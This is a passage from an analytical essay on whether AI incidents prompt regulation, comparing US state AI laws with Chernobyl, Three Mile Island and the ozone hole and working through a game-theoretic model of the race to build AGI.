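Timing alone is weak evidence that a viral AI incident prompted a law, because such incidents are so frequent. Newsom signed SB 53 into law 34 days after the Raines sued OpenAI, and Pritzker did the same with SB 315, 90 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. But about 60 per cent of the days between late October 2023 and early July 2026 fell within 90 days after one of the period's seven best-known episodes, so a law signed on a random day would probably have seemed to follow a scandal.

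Incidents may still have helped these laws pass. ChatGPT put advanced AI on legislators' agendas, and Mythos may have won votes in Illinois. But incidents explain the laws' timing better than their content, which took shape through a veto, an expert report and copying between states. Baumgartner and colleagues expect something like this in a federal system, where supporters of a policy that fails nationally can try the states. However, Congress could override these state laws.

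### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

Most of the AI measures that have lasted are national or local. Writers on AI policy often look to nuclear accidents and the ozone layer for conditions that lead to lasting international agreements. They suggest five conditions: existing institutions, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests and an available remedy.

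The reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down on 28 March 1979. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) describes the harm as too small to measure and says the accident reinforced safety regulation that was already tightening. The US nuclear industry created a body whose members inspected one another's plants, but governments did not agree on any new treaty.

When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, contamination spread across Europe. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later, before the Soviet government admitted the accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had technical experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. Five months after the explosion, the agency's members adopted two treaties. One required countries to give early warning of an accident, and the other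 covered emergency help.

The ozone case began with a prediction rather than an accident. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987. Governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the scientists published, although AI Impacts lists it as a result of the discovery. The discovery therefore sped up a process already under way.

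| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | UN Environment Programme |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Not fully when countries signed |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aligned politics | Little demand for a treaty | Yes | Yes, by 1987 |
| Available remedy | Mostly national | Yes | Yes, CFC substitutes were coming |
| Binding treaty | None | Two, after 5 months | One, after 28 months |

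The clearest difference between the two nuclear accidents is that only one caused harm across borders. That harm gave other governments a reason to demand a treaty, so it probably also helped align their interests. The ozone case suggests that governments can agree on a treaty before the cause is fully proven, because the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the hole to CFCs came out about two weeks after the signing.

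These cases are a weak test of the conditions, which were partly derived from them. The Fukushima accident of 2011 offers some further support. The cause was clear and the IAEA already existed, but most of the harm was in Japan, and the agency's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan. Covid-19 had enormous effects across borders, and a relevant institution already existed, yet countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and the United States stayed out. Disputes over the virus's origin and rivalry between the US and China made cooperation harder.

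A serious AI incident might resemble Covid-19 more than Chernobyl. Radioactive fallout can be traced to one reactor, but a power grid failure could be caused by the AI model, the company using it, an attacker or old software. Some countries have AI testing institutes, but no international body has the IAEA's mix of expertise and authority. The US and China both signed the non-binding Bletchley declaration in 2023, but each has since treated the other's progress as a reason to develop AI faster.

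### Whether a warning shot would change policy

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI think a warning shot could lead to regulation where arguments have not. Most Americans already say they want more regulation but rank other problems higher, so an incident would only need to change their priorities. It would also show everyone at once that the danger was real. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 offers some support for this view. It ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which DeLeo and colleagues treat as a case of lasting change.

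*AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a panel in Dublin about which shocks might lead to regulation. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University thought that more incidents involving children would bring more rules if companies were slow to reduce the risks. Simon MacDougall, a privacy executive, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation". He thought that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine also matter.

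A sceptical analysis from 2026, by writers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists eight requirements for a successful warning shot:

1. It is likely to happen.
2. It happens early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
3. It makes a strong emotional impression.
4. It happens suddenly, so that people do not get used to it gradually.
5. It surprises people enough to change their beliefs.
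6. People attribute it to AI.
7. It creates hostility to further AI development, rather than demand for more AI.
8. A credible policy is ready, with well-placed supporters.

The analysis applies the first seven factors to several scenarios, leaving out the eighth because it depends on preparation rather than the event. An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and governments might respond by using more AI in medicine. A cyberattack on water or power supplies would be easier to connect with AI. But people are used to hearing about hacking, and the obvious remedy is AI that finds software flaws before attackers do. The reaction to Mythos partly fits this pattern, because the White House wanted wider access to the model for itself.

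Eight requirements are hard to meet together. If an event had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each one, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight only 17 per cent of the time. But there may be many events, and with ten independent events at those odds, the chance that at least one would meet all eight is 84 per cent. The sceptics' best reply is that the events are not independent. If every cyberattack increases demand for AI defences, a hundred cyberattacks may be no more likely than one to meet all the requirements.

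The list also sets a high standard because it concerns measures strong enough to stop companies building AI more capable than any human. Smaller policy changes have needed much less. Lawsuits against chatbot companies built up slowly, which fails the fourth requirement, yet several states passed laws. Mythos had caused no known harm when Trump signed his order on testing. The AI record therefore suggests that incidents can lead to modest rules, but it gives little reason to expect them to bring about a halt.

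### A race in which the disaster cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses game theory to argue that warning shots alone will not slow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work. In the model, two rivals each decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The first to do so, the leader, pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability *π*. If it is not, a catastrophe costs each rival *D*. The follower gets a share *S* of the value of a safe system, so the expected payoffs are

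Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Each rival deploys once leading pays more than following. The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. That leaves a threshold of

*V* = *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0. Each rival will deploy once the AGI's value, *V*, reaches 12.5. If *D* is 100, however, the leader expects to gain overall only when *V* exceeds 37.5. When *V* is between 12.5 and 37.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both rivals are willing to deploy at an expected loss because they think following would be worse.

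If a warning shot convinces both rivals that the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, would be 1,000 instead of 100, the point at which deployment is worthwhile rises to 262.5, but the rivals still deploy at 12.5. If each also thinks its own system is safer than its competitor's, the warning can speed up the race. A rival that puts its own chance of safety at 80 per cent and its competitor's at 75 per cent will deploy at 6.25 when *D* is 100, and even lower when *D* is larger.

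Tan lists as a limitation the assumption that both rivals would lose the same amount. That assumption matters less than it seems, because each rival compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower. The result depends much more on the assumption that if one rival waits, the other will deploy. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and suppose that nothing is gained or lost if neither deploys. With *S* at 0, the threshold becomes

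*V* = [*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*.

| Chance that the other rival deploys | Threshold if *D* is 100 | Threshold if *D* is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |

The prospect of disaster drops out of each rival's decision only when each is certain that the other will go ahead. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the other will hold back, a more frightening catastrophe gives a rival more reason to wait. A warning shot could therefore work by making each side think the other had become more cautious. Tan cites a 2025 model from the RAND Corporation, a think tank, in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. In that model the rivals choose before the race begins, while Tan assumes they are already racing.

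A warning shot might also change *π*. If it persuaded both rivals that their systems were only 40 per cent likely to be safe, the threshold in Tan's formula would double, from 12.5 to 25. Sharing the benefits by giving the follower a quarter of the value also raises the threshold to 25.

Companies sometimes wait, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic did with Mythos. But neither company thought that waiting meant giving up permanent control of the world economy, which is roughly what losing means in Tan's model. Their restraint is therefore only weak evidence of how they would behave near the end of such a race.

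Tan writes in the abstract that warning shots "will fail", but makes an exception in the paper for those that lead governments to change the payoffs through laws and agreements. A penalty that only the leader would pay does not cancel out. In the example above, a liability of 100 for an unsafe system would raise the threshold from 12.5 to 37.5. The liability would have to be 2*D* to make the leader weigh both rivals' losses. Nobody could pay that after a global catastrophe, so Tan proposes that developers deposit money in advance and lose it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification.

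### Laws written for the last incident

Laws passed in a hurry may deal only with the incident that prompted them. Both the robocall ruling and the Take It Down Act have gaps of this kind. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is not evidence that policymakers have learned from it, since many such laws only give more money to existing programmes. The treaties that followed Chernobyl within five months likewise covered only warnings and help after an accident. A binding treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves did not come until 1994.

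Supporters of early action reply that even a narrow law can build the capacity to handle the next incident. The inspection system that American nuclear companies created after Three Mile Island became a model for an international one after Chernobyl. South Korea's 2020 deepfake law and the US testing institute also gave officials a starting point when the next scandal broke or the next powerful model came out.

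Laws that create inspectors, reporting duties or enforcement powers are more adaptable than a ban on one kind of image or call, because officials can use them against problems that nobody foresaw. But an institution can stay open and still lose much of its value, as when officials told the US institute to stop publishing its model reviews.

California's incident reports could alert regulators to new dangers before they become scandals, if companies recognise and report them. The Illinois audits will not provide an outside check until 2028, which would be too late for a serious incident in 2027.
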